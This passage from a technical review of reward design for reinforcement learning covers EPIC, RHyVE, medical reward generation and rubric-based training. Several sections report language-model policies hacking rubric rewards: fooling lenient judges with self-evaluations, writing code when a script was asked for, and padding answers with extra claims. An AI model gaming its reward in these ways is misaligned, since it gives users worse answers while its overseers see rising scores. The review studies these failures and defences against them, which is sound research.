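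This can make a reward favour an early death over longer survival. In their printed reward for sepsis, the potential halves every 48 hours to discourage long stays, and γ is 0.99 per hour. Suppose one patient dies after 24 hours with a health score of 0.3, and another is still alive after 72 hours with a score of 0.8. The last-state term is 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.79 = 0.17 for the first patient and 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.49 = 0.14 for the second. If both started equally ill, the patient who died gets the higher reward, even before the formula subtracts the cost of the longer treatment. These scores are invented, and higher reward did tend to go with survival on the real records, but a designer should still test a reward like this on patients who died early.

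### Distance from a reference reward

If a trusted reward exists, one can compare a candidate with it directly. Two rewards can differ in scale or shaping and still have the same optimal policies, so subtracting one from the other isn't enough. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that is unaffected by scale, shaping and added constants.

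The calculation has two steps. The first removes shaping by replacing each reward r with

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + average of [γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are a state, an action and the next state, and the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′ and subtracts the average reward for leaving s. The last term is a constant. If r is only a shaping term, everything cancels and C is zero.

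The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over many transitions and turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A perfect correlation gives 0, no correlation gives 0.71 and a perfect negative correlation gives 1.

The EPIC paper proves that the distance between two rewards limits how far the best policy for one can score below the optimum on the other. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in new environments.

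A small distance is therefore reassuring, but a large one doesn't mean that a reward is bad. Eureka's reward for turning an object had a correlation of −0.26 with the expert's, which the formula converts to a distance of 0.79, and it still trained a better policy. (EPIC would remove shaping before computing the correlation, so its own figure might differ.)

Ignoring constants is also risky in tasks that end on success, because an extra +1 per step rewards the robot for taking longer. A comparison of individual steps can miss this. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out another weakness: EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Reward code may have a similar problem. If a term calculates speed from two positions, a random pair of states may imply that a cup crossed the room in a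 single step.

The main obstacle to using EPIC is that it needs a trustworthy reference reward, and someone who already has one rarely needs a language model to write another. EPIC is more useful for benchmarks, or for checking how far a rewritten reward differs from an approved version.

### Short training runs from the same checkpoint

Finding out what a policy learns from a reward requires training the policy. One shortcut is to train briefly on each candidate reward and keep the best. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied when such comparisons are reliable.

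RHyVE pauses training at a checkpoint and copies the policy together with the rest of the training state. It trains each copy on a different candidate reward for a fixed number of updates, then scores all the copies with the same task metric. Because the copies are identical at first, no candidate gets a better starting point. RHyVE repeats the comparison to see how often the same candidate wins and by how much. If one candidate wins consistently, it becomes the reward for the whole of training. If one candidate wins early and another consistently wins later, training switches from the first to the second. If the results are unclear, RHyVE doesn't force a switch.

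The main test used a simulated cabinet task and three structured rewards, including a dense one for early learning and one that followed the task closely. At checkpoint 500, when the policy was still weak, none of the four comparisons was reliable, and in three of them the most frequent winner won only half the repeats. At checkpoint 1,000, runs of 200 or 400 updates produced the same winner every time.

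Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings become informative once the policy is competent enough, but their detailed results are less consistent. At checkpoint 1,500, one candidate did better in runs of 50 and 100 updates and another did better in runs of 400, although all three run lengths met the paper's standard for reliability. At checkpoint 2,000, no run length met it. A brief run shows which reward helps most over the next few updates, and this may not be the best reward for the rest of training.

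They also trained policies briefly on the dense reward before switching to the task-faithful one. The results below are averages over eight training runs with different random starting points (seeds).

| Training on the cabinet task | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task-faithful reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
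| Switch after a warm-up of 50 epochs | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Switch after a warm-up of 100 epochs | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The 50-epoch warm-up had the best averages, but the runs varied widely. Training without a switch reached a higher peak on three of the eight seeds, and the difference in peak success wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.305). Extra training alone closed about 70% of the gap in peak success but didn't improve final success. Policies trained without the switch tended to learn the task and then lose the ability to do it. The switch helped with this problem, although a final success of 0.163 is still low.

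It is also unclear how much the ranking test contributed to this result. The successful switch came at epoch 50, apparently long before the first reliable comparison at checkpoint 1,000. Another table in the paper lists a peak of only 0.185 for a direct switch at epoch 50. However, Wu and colleagues chose the 50-epoch schedule using three seeds and then checked it on the other five, where it averaged 0.394, compared with 0.259 for training without a switch.

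When language models wrote the rewards, the results depended on the set of candidates. In a minimally filtered set, the 50-epoch warm-up raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639. In a lightly curated set, the warm-up raised the average only from 0.145 to 0.207, and the selection procedure selected the no-switch option. That option scored 0.298 on the held-out seeds in one table and 0.125 in another.

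Wu and colleagues present RHyVE as a way to check small sets of candidates, and say that it is neither a universal scheduler nor a guarantee of safe switching. Every method they tested reached the maximum score on a ball-balancing task and failed on a cube-stacking task. When they increased the set of candidates for the cabinet task from three to ten, the top pick was right half the time, down from every time. Eureka generates 16 candidates per round, so RHyVE couldn't simply replace Eureka's full training runs.

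### Direct code generation in intensive care

Researchers can't test an experimental policy on patients, so Xu and colleagues compared rewards using hospital records. They asked GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max to write a reward in one attempt from a task description and a list of available measurements. Their own method, medR, requires the potential-based form described above. It generates 20 candidates and selects one by how well its scores track patients' outcomes, recent measurements and efficient treatment.

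The trained policies were scored with weighted importance sampling, which estimates a policy's results by giving more weight to recorded patients whose doctors made the decisions the policy would probably have made. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly by GPT-5 | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| Written directly by Qwen3-Max | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
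| Hand-written progress reward | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Xu and colleagues call the results of direct generation "consistently suboptimal". For example, the scores from GPT-5's reward for sepsis correlated well with a measure of survival and stable organ function (0.73), but less well with efficient treatment (0.50). The correlations for medR were 0.68 and 0.69, respectively. A policy trained on GPT-5's reward might therefore use more treatment than needed to achieve good outcomes.

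The comparison is less clear-cut than it looks because medR could choose among 20 candidates, while the other models had one attempt each, and medR's selection rule included the correlations. For dialysis, the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, and the main evidence is that the policy agreed with doctors' doses 66% of the time with medR and GPT-4, compared with 54% for direct generation. But medR with a smaller model has the same dialysis agreement figures as Qwen3-Max's direct reward to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

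The final scores also depend on a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. By this measure, every trained policy did far better than the doctors, who scored −54.5 on sepsis. The policies seem more likely to have matched DeepSeek-R1's reward than to all be so much better at treating patients. The study still supports distrusting a reward written in one attempt, which agrees with Cardenoso and Caarls's findings for robots.

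### Does automated search overfit?

People also design rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that this method was used in all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process. These researchers adjusted the weights or terms of a reward until the algorithm learned a policy that satisfied them.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. Their computational experiments confirmed that people can overfit a reward to a learning algorithm and its settings, so good results with one set-up may not carry over to another. Experts also overfitted their rewards in a controlled study that imitated how they usually work, and they tended to judge each action in each state separately. The algorithm maximises the sum of these scores,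 so scores that look sensible individually can specify the wrong task, as in the example of the robot that earned more by failing slowly.

Eureka's search has the same weakness in principle, because it compares the candidates for a task using one algorithm and one group of settings. Retraining the best candidate five times guards against a lucky run, but it doesn't test whether the reward works with other settings. A search through 400 candidates also has more chances to find a reward that works only with those settings than a person who tries ten. Booth and colleagues studied people, so their results don't show how large the effect is for automated search.

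This kind of overfitting may be harmless if the engineer needs only one policy and discards the reward afterwards. It becomes a problem when someone reuses the reward with a different algorithm or treats it as a description of what the task requires.

A flawed task metric is a more serious problem, because a larger search makes it worse. Suppose the metric counts objects removed from a table, and one candidate reward in a hundred trains a robot to sweep everything into a bin, glasses included, which earns the highest score. If the candidates are independent, the chance of finding such a reward is 15% in a search of 16 candidates and 98% in a search of 400. A search that finds one will select it.

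Retraining with another algorithm wouldn't expose this fault, since the robot with the bin could score just as well. Testing on new random seeds, as Wu and colleagues did, wouldn't expose it either, because the metric stays the same. Someone has to watch the robot, or use a measure that played no part in the search, such as the number of broken glasses.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The method infers which true objectives could explain that reward and plans cautiously where they might disagree. If the designer tested the table-clearing robot only on plastic cups, the lack of a term for breakage is weak evidence about whether the owner minds broken glass. A robot using this method should therefore be careful when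 it first handles a wine glass.

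## Scoring behaviour with a language model and written criteria

Reward code cannot express some goals, because no simulator measures whether a negotiator is stubborn or medical advice is sound. A language model can read a description of the behaviour and score that behaviour directly, but it then has to judge nearly every attempt the policy makes.

### A language model as the reward function

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with GPT-3 in *Reward Design with Language Models*. Their prompt contains a task description, the user's objective, a text version of what the policy just did, and a question asking whether this behaviour meets the objective. A small hand-written program turns the model's answer into a reward of 1 or 0. The user states the objective once, before training, in a phrase or through a few labelled examples.

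The experiments covered three kinds of task. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. The policy had to learn when a particular user would reject an offer, such as whenever she gets less than 30%. In four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt described a well-known objective, such as equal payoffs, without any examples. In DealOrNoDeal, the policy bargains over books, hats and balls in a style such as "stubborn" or "versatile". For each style, GPT-3 saw three example negotiations with labels and short explanations, but no definition of the style.

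Kwon and colleagues had precise definitions of the objectives. They kept these out of the prompts and used them to check GPT-3's labels and the trained policies. In the table, the baseline for the Ultimatum Game and DealOrNoDeal is a small model trained on the same examples, and the baseline for the two-player games is GPT-3 without the objective in its prompt.

| Task | Label accuracy: GPT-3 | Label accuracy: comparison | Policy accuracy: GPT-3 | Policy accuracy: comparison | Policy accuracy: true reward |
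|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the two-player games, the policies were more accurate than the labels because a policy needs to find only one correct outcome. GPT-3 did worse on most objectives when Kwon and colleagues shuffled the payoffs, and they suspect the standard versions were in its training data.

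With ten examples of the Ultimatum Game, the small model labelled about as well as GPT-3. With a single example, GPT-3 stayed accurate if the example came with an explanation, but its accuracy fell by 32% on average without one. In DealOrNoDeal, the small model needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3.

In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style, then labelled and explained three negotiations. They rated the policy trained on their examples 3.7 out of 5 on average, against 1.6 for a policy trained on the same examples with the labels reversed. This shows the method can distinguish a style from its opposite, which is easier than capturing the details of someone's preference.

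The rewards in these experiments were all yes or no, so a nearly good negotiation got the same reward as a very bad one. With written criteria, a language model can give partial credit.

### From a rubric to a policy update

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on medical and science questions by scoring its answers against rubrics. For each prompt, a stronger language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, guided by a reference answer from the dataset. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers convert these labels to weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Pitfalls are phrased positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns credit for avoiding them.

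During training, the policy writes 16 answers to the same prompt. A judge model checks each answer against each criterion and returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is

reward = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and cᵢ is the verdict. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever, and the judge returns these verdicts on one answer:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
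|---|---|---|
| Lists the symptoms that need urgent care | 3 | 1 |
| Explains how to work out a safe dose of medicine | 2 | 0 |
| Recommends fluids | 1 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 |

The answer earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 of the 7 available points, so its reward is 5/7, or 0.71.

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then compares the answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers score 7/7, 5/7, 5/7 and 3/7, the average is 5/7 and the standard deviation is 0.20, so the adjusted scores are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The algorithm makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and the two in the middle have no effect. If every answer in the group meets the same criteria, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

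Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the formula, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

Checking criteria one by one requires many verdicts. One pass through 20,000 prompts, with 16 answers each, produces 320,000 answers and between 2 and 6 million verdicts. This is a strong reason to use a cheap judge model, and Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini.

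### Evidence that rubrics help

*Rubrics as Rewards* mainly compares its rubric methods with a judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method used a single overall score rather than a weighted sum. Its relative improvement over the judge without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

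A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. All the policies below were trained on HealthBench prompts and scored on 1,000 others.

| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
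| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone gave most of the improvement. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well, and combining the two added another 4 points. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses scoring against a reference answer, but the difference here is only 0.3 points. The comparison with human rubrics is more encouraging, because it suggests that a model given a good reference answer can write criteria about as useful for training as those written by people.

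GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main HealthBench evaluation, so part of the gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is less open to this objection because the test has known answers.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (2025) introduced a simpler way to use criteria. Checklist scores determine which of two answers is better, and the policy trains directly on these pairs, without reinforcement learning. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) reran this method on a small Qwen model and compared it with reinforcement learning on the same kind of checklist. Both methods improved scores on two tests of instruction following. Training on pairs raised the InfoBench score from 78.1 to 84.2, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.3. Reinforcement learning did better on the strictest FollowBench score, raising it from 71.4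 to 75.6, compared with 74.3 for training on pairs.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares rubric training with plain imitation across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue. Reinforcement learning with rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 39.2 to 45.6, while imitating example answers from a rubric dataset raised it to 45.0. An 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 44.0 to 50.4 with rubrics and to 49.9 with imitation. Rubrics had a clear advantage on GPQA-Diamond, where imitation made both models worse, but imitation did better on HealthBench. Rubric rewards therefore improve on the original model, but the evidence that they beat simpler training is weaker and depends on the task.

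### How bad answers earn full marks

A rubric may lack a criterion it needs. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts the city in Asia. The generated rubric checks only the capital, so the answer receives full reward.

A criterion can also be present but too loosely worded. In another of their examples, a rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct definition must include, so a wrong definition passes. Li and colleagues found that, during training, a policy wrote Python code when a user had asked for a sports broadcast script, because the rubric checked only whether the output was "a script".

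Even a precise criterion fails if the judge model accepts a false claim. The answer about the toddler's fever could say that its dose is adjusted for the child's weight and then give an adult dose. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which policies fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

All these faults show up in the training record as rising reward, but they need different fixes. A better judge won't catch an answer that puts Paris on the wrong continent if no criterion in the rubric covers that mistake. When the judge accepts whatever an answer claims about itself, a longer rubric won't help.

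### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tell these faults apart by having a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judge the same answers again. If the training judge marks a criterion as met and all three panel models mark it as unmet, this counts as a judge error. If the panel also finds that an answer meets the rubric but judges it worse when the rubric is hidden, the fault lies in the rubric.

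Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. On ordinary medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of verdicts and wrongly gave credit in 10%. The error rate was much higher among criteria that the judge began to credit during training. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited since the previous checkpoint that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts.

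With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training, because training favours the answers that the judge overrates.

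Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort, by cause, 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited an answer with meeting a criterion. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion, such as giving a dose but not how often to repeat it. In 35%, the judge assumed something that the answer didn't state. In 29%, the answer covered the right topic without making the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were almost the same for both.

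Judges vary widely in accuracy on difficult cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on judge errors, reports that the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85% on the harder half of disputed criteria, where guessing would give 50%.

A policy also needs time to find a judge's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in the judge and observe when the policy begins to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less closely tied to the task. An auditing model without access to the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy exploited a bias.

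Running a panel of expensive models throughout training isn't always practical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't require a judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judge's reward was still rising at or near the end of training, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

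The stronger judge left some problems unsolved. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts when it was shown the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when it wasn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers became more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

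Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward answers too much for what they include. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided something undesirable. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This explanation fits the data, but the evidence for it is correlational, and the researchers ran each set-up only once. They also used a panel of models rather than doctors to compare the answers, although the panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another.

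### When easy criteria outweigh the important one

A policy can also exploit the weighted sum, even if the judge scores every criterion correctly. In the fever example, an answer that lists only the urgent symptoms scores 3/7, while one that omits them but meets the other three criteria scores 4/7.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this causes much of the damage that Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to gaps in the rubric. Its medical experiments use two scores. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria for each HealthBench case, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on and that were not used in training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but reduced appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy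 wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

The paper includes a test that takes little compute and could have predicted this before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward. The table compares the weighted sum with ProRubric, the alternative the paper proposes.

| Edit to the answer | Change with a weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
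|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point. With the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by no more than this noise, and naming an extra item raised it by more than the deletion lowered it.

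ProRubric has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it and doesn't trigger a "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care. If the first two criteria in the fever example form a group worth 5 and the other two form a group worth 2, the answer that leaves out the urgent symptoms scores 2/7 instead of 4/7. But the answer that lists only those symptoms drops from 3/7 to 0. Grouping can therefore also remove credit for a partly correct answer, and the result depends on how the criteria are grouped.

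With ProRubric, appropriateness was 36.8 and coverage was 35.0. Both scores were better than with the weighted sum, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that an overall score works better than a sum. Cutting answer length by 42% had no effect on appropriateness.

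How the criteria are combined matters, but more than half the loss remains, and gaps in the rubric could explain some of it. The problem also varies by subject. Judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained policy in writing and dialogue but disagreed with each other about science.

### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, the system that Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose, searches for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. A language model writes a deliberately bad answer that should satisfy every criterion. The judge checks whether the answer gets full marks, and a separate model checks whether it has a serious defect. If both checks pass, another model rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are still there. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier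 if three in a row bring no change.

In the Paris example, the repaired rubric also checks the city's location, but an answer could still put Paris in Europe and get its population wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" would cover more errors, but the judge would need all the facts to apply it.

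Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics written in one attempt gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for RubricArmor and 74.0% for the strongest competing method. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than longer lists. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing a bad answer, RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7%. Some of the resulting repairs to the rubrics probably penalised good answers for unconfirmed defects.

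The repaired rubrics also helped in training. Across three policies and five measures, RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 cases. For one 7-billion-parameter policy, it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 28.9% to 33.6%. A rubric written in one attempt raised it to 30.2%, and the best competing method raised it to 32.4%. The win rate is corrected for answer length because policies can often win comparisons just by writing more.

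RubricArmor addresses missing and loosely worded criteria. Its evidence on reward hacking is indirect, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured the final quality of the policies and didn't track wrongly given credit during training. RubricArmor also doesn't change the training judge, and any defect that the quality model doesn't detect will remain in the rubric. A policy in training may still find a loophole that the attacker didn't find.

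### Updating criteria during training

Li and colleagues' system, CARE, repairs rubrics as loopholes appear. Before training, GPT-4.1 is given the rubric and writes a good answer to each prompt, which two other models check. During training, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with this reference answer. If the policy seems to be exploiting a criterion, the judge rewrites it or adds a new one that forbids the trick. Breaking one of these new rules reduces the whole reward to zero, so the policy can't compensate by scoring well on other criteria. If the judge finds no trick, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and makes the rubric stricter on that point.

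For the broadcast script, the existing criterion was loosely worded, so CARE added one asking whether the script was for a sports broadcast and not a computer program. In another case, the policy answered an Arabic prompt in a mixture of Arabic and Chinese characters. No criterion covered the language of the response, so CARE added a rule to keep to the language of the prompt.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used in the checklist comparison, CARE scored 86.7 on InfoBench and 78.4 on FollowBench, compared with 83.3 and 75.6 for fixed rubrics. Adding two general rules against reward hacking to the fixed rubrics took very little work and raised their scores to 84.6 and 76.3, about 38% and 25% of CARE's improvement.

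Li and colleagues also compared a policy's answers with the GPT-4.1 reference answers throughout 300 training steps. The win rate peaked at around step 100 and then declined with fixed rubrics, but kept rising with CARE and reached 47%. This measure favours CARE somewhat, because CARE used answers from GPT-4.1 to revise its rubrics.

The reference answers are essential. When Li and colleagues had people check CARE's decisions about reward hacking, they agreed with 99% of the decisions made with reference answers and 67% of those made without. Repairing rubrics without reference answers led to a score of 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 from leaving the rubrics alone. Both scores are for a policy without earlier instruction training, so they are lower than those above. Rewriting criteria on bad evidence can therefore do more harm than keeping a fixed rubric.

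CARE also updates each rubric less often than "every step" suggests. It revises a rubric when its prompt comes up, and the revision takes effect when that prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later. The policy sees each prompt about three times in 300 steps, so revised rubrics have only about two chances per prompt to influence the policy. CARE doesn't make the judge more accurate on ordinary criteria either, although a more specific criterion may be easier to judge correctly.

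### Hiding some criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides part of the rubric at each training step without changing its wording. Many generated rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy may satisfy on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains. If the criterion is often hidden, this opening raises the reward less reliably.

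The method removes a random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. In the fever example, removing the criterion on plain language leaves a total weight of 6, and the answer that earned 5/7 now earns 4/6. Removing the dose criterion instead gives it 5/5. Within a step, the method scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, since otherwise two identical answers could get different rewards.

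Yang, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training. Every 20 steps, they checked the policies with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on benchmarks outside the training data. These are the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | HealthBench-Hard: best | HealthBench-Hard: late average | ResearchQA: best | ResearchQA: late average |
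|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, which tests answers to research questions, the policy lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. On the same benchmark, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected fell from 37% to 30%. Results for smaller models were less consistent, and each condition had only one run.

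Hiding too many criteria removes useful information. In tests on medical prompts, hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none. Hiding near-duplicates together worked better than hiding the same share of criteria independently, because any copy left visible would keep rewarding the same trick. A method that instead gives more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below the 28.2 for the full rubric.

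Rubric Dropout mainly addresses simple tricks that satisfy a loose criterion or a lenient judge. It can't supply a missing criterion, and it sometimes hides an important one. When the criterion about symptoms that need urgent care is hidden, an answer that omits those symptoms can earn full marks for that step.

The table also points to a simpler remedy, stopping training earlier. The best checkpoint trained on the full rubric scored 31.2 on HealthBench-Hard and 67.5 on ResearchQA, both higher than the late averages with dropout. Choosing that checkpoint requires occasional checks by a stronger judge, or a signal like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose, because the training judge's score kept rising after the answers had started to get worse.

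## Turning one person's feedback into a reward

Reward code and rubrics mostly cover what their author expected to matter. Someone who watches the trained policy may notice something else, such as a robot that runs fast but looks about to fall over. A language model can rewrite the reward code to follow that person's comments. It can also summarise their history in a short text that a reward model takes as input, or turn their choices into statements they can correct.

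### Comments that change reward code

Eureka's automated search needs a task metric, and a goal such as running with a stable gait is hard to express as one. For such goals, Ma and colleagues replaced the metric with a person's feedback. GPT-4 writes one reward function per round instead of 16, the system trains a policy on it, and the person watches the result and comments in everyday language. The comment replaces the automatic training report in the next prompt.

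They used this method to teach the simulated humanoid to run. An early reward function rewarded forward speed, an upright torso and alternating legs, and penalised jumping. The person commented that the robot moved like a duck, with its torso very low. GPT-4 doubled the weight on the upright torso and added a reward for height and a penalty for a low torso. The robot then hopped on one foot. In response to the next comment, GPT-4 added penalties for unequal use of the legs and for fast rotation, but dropped the penalty for a low torso. The person asked for it back, and GPT-4 restored it. GPT-4 had also dropped the reward for height in the same rewrite, but the person didn't mention it and GPT-4 never restored it.

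Ma and colleagues then showed two videos in random order to 20 students who had no part in the research. One video showed a humanoid trained on the reward shaped by comments, and the other showed one trained on the best reward from the automated search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which ran a little slower but more steadily. The automated search had selected rewards by speed alone, so it didn't favour a steady gait. The test suggests that a few comments can supply criteria that a metric leaves out. But it compared only one policy of each kind, so it doesn't show how reliably the method would work with another person or in a second run.

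The printed code also contains faults that nobody could spot in a video. The penalty for jumping is supposed to detect when both feet are off the ground but, judging by the order in which the simulator lists its observations, the code reads the forces at two joints instead of the foot sensors. The reward for alternating legs uses the difference between two joint positions at a single moment, so a robot could earn it by holding one fixed pose. Both terms were already in the reward when the robot learned to hop. GPT-4 responded to the person's comment by adding new terms and left the faulty ones in place.

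### Votes instead of a task metric

If GPT-4 writes only one candidate reward per round, a bad idea wastes the whole round. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) kept Eureka's 16 candidates per round and asked people to compare the resulting policies. They argue that anyone who could write a good metric for a task like driving could probably write a good reward for it too.

The evaluators watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long. They pick the better one or call a tie, and tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players, turns the votes into a score for each reward. All scores start at 1500, and the difference between two scores corresponds to a probability:

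P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of b − score of a) / 400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. GPT-4 then writes the next generation of rewards. About half the time it changes one component of an existing reward, and otherwise it combines the best components of two. The prompt includes the evaluators' comments on those existing rewards. Unlike Eureka, which continues only with the winner of each round, REvolve keeps a pool of good rewards, so a useful component can survive in a reward that didn't come first.

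Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on simulated driving, humanoid running and a robot hand that opens a door. They also ran Eureka with the same kind of human feedback, and they ran both systems with hand-written metrics and automatic reports. New evaluators then compared the best policies.

| Source of the policy | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
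| REvolve with human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with a metric | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
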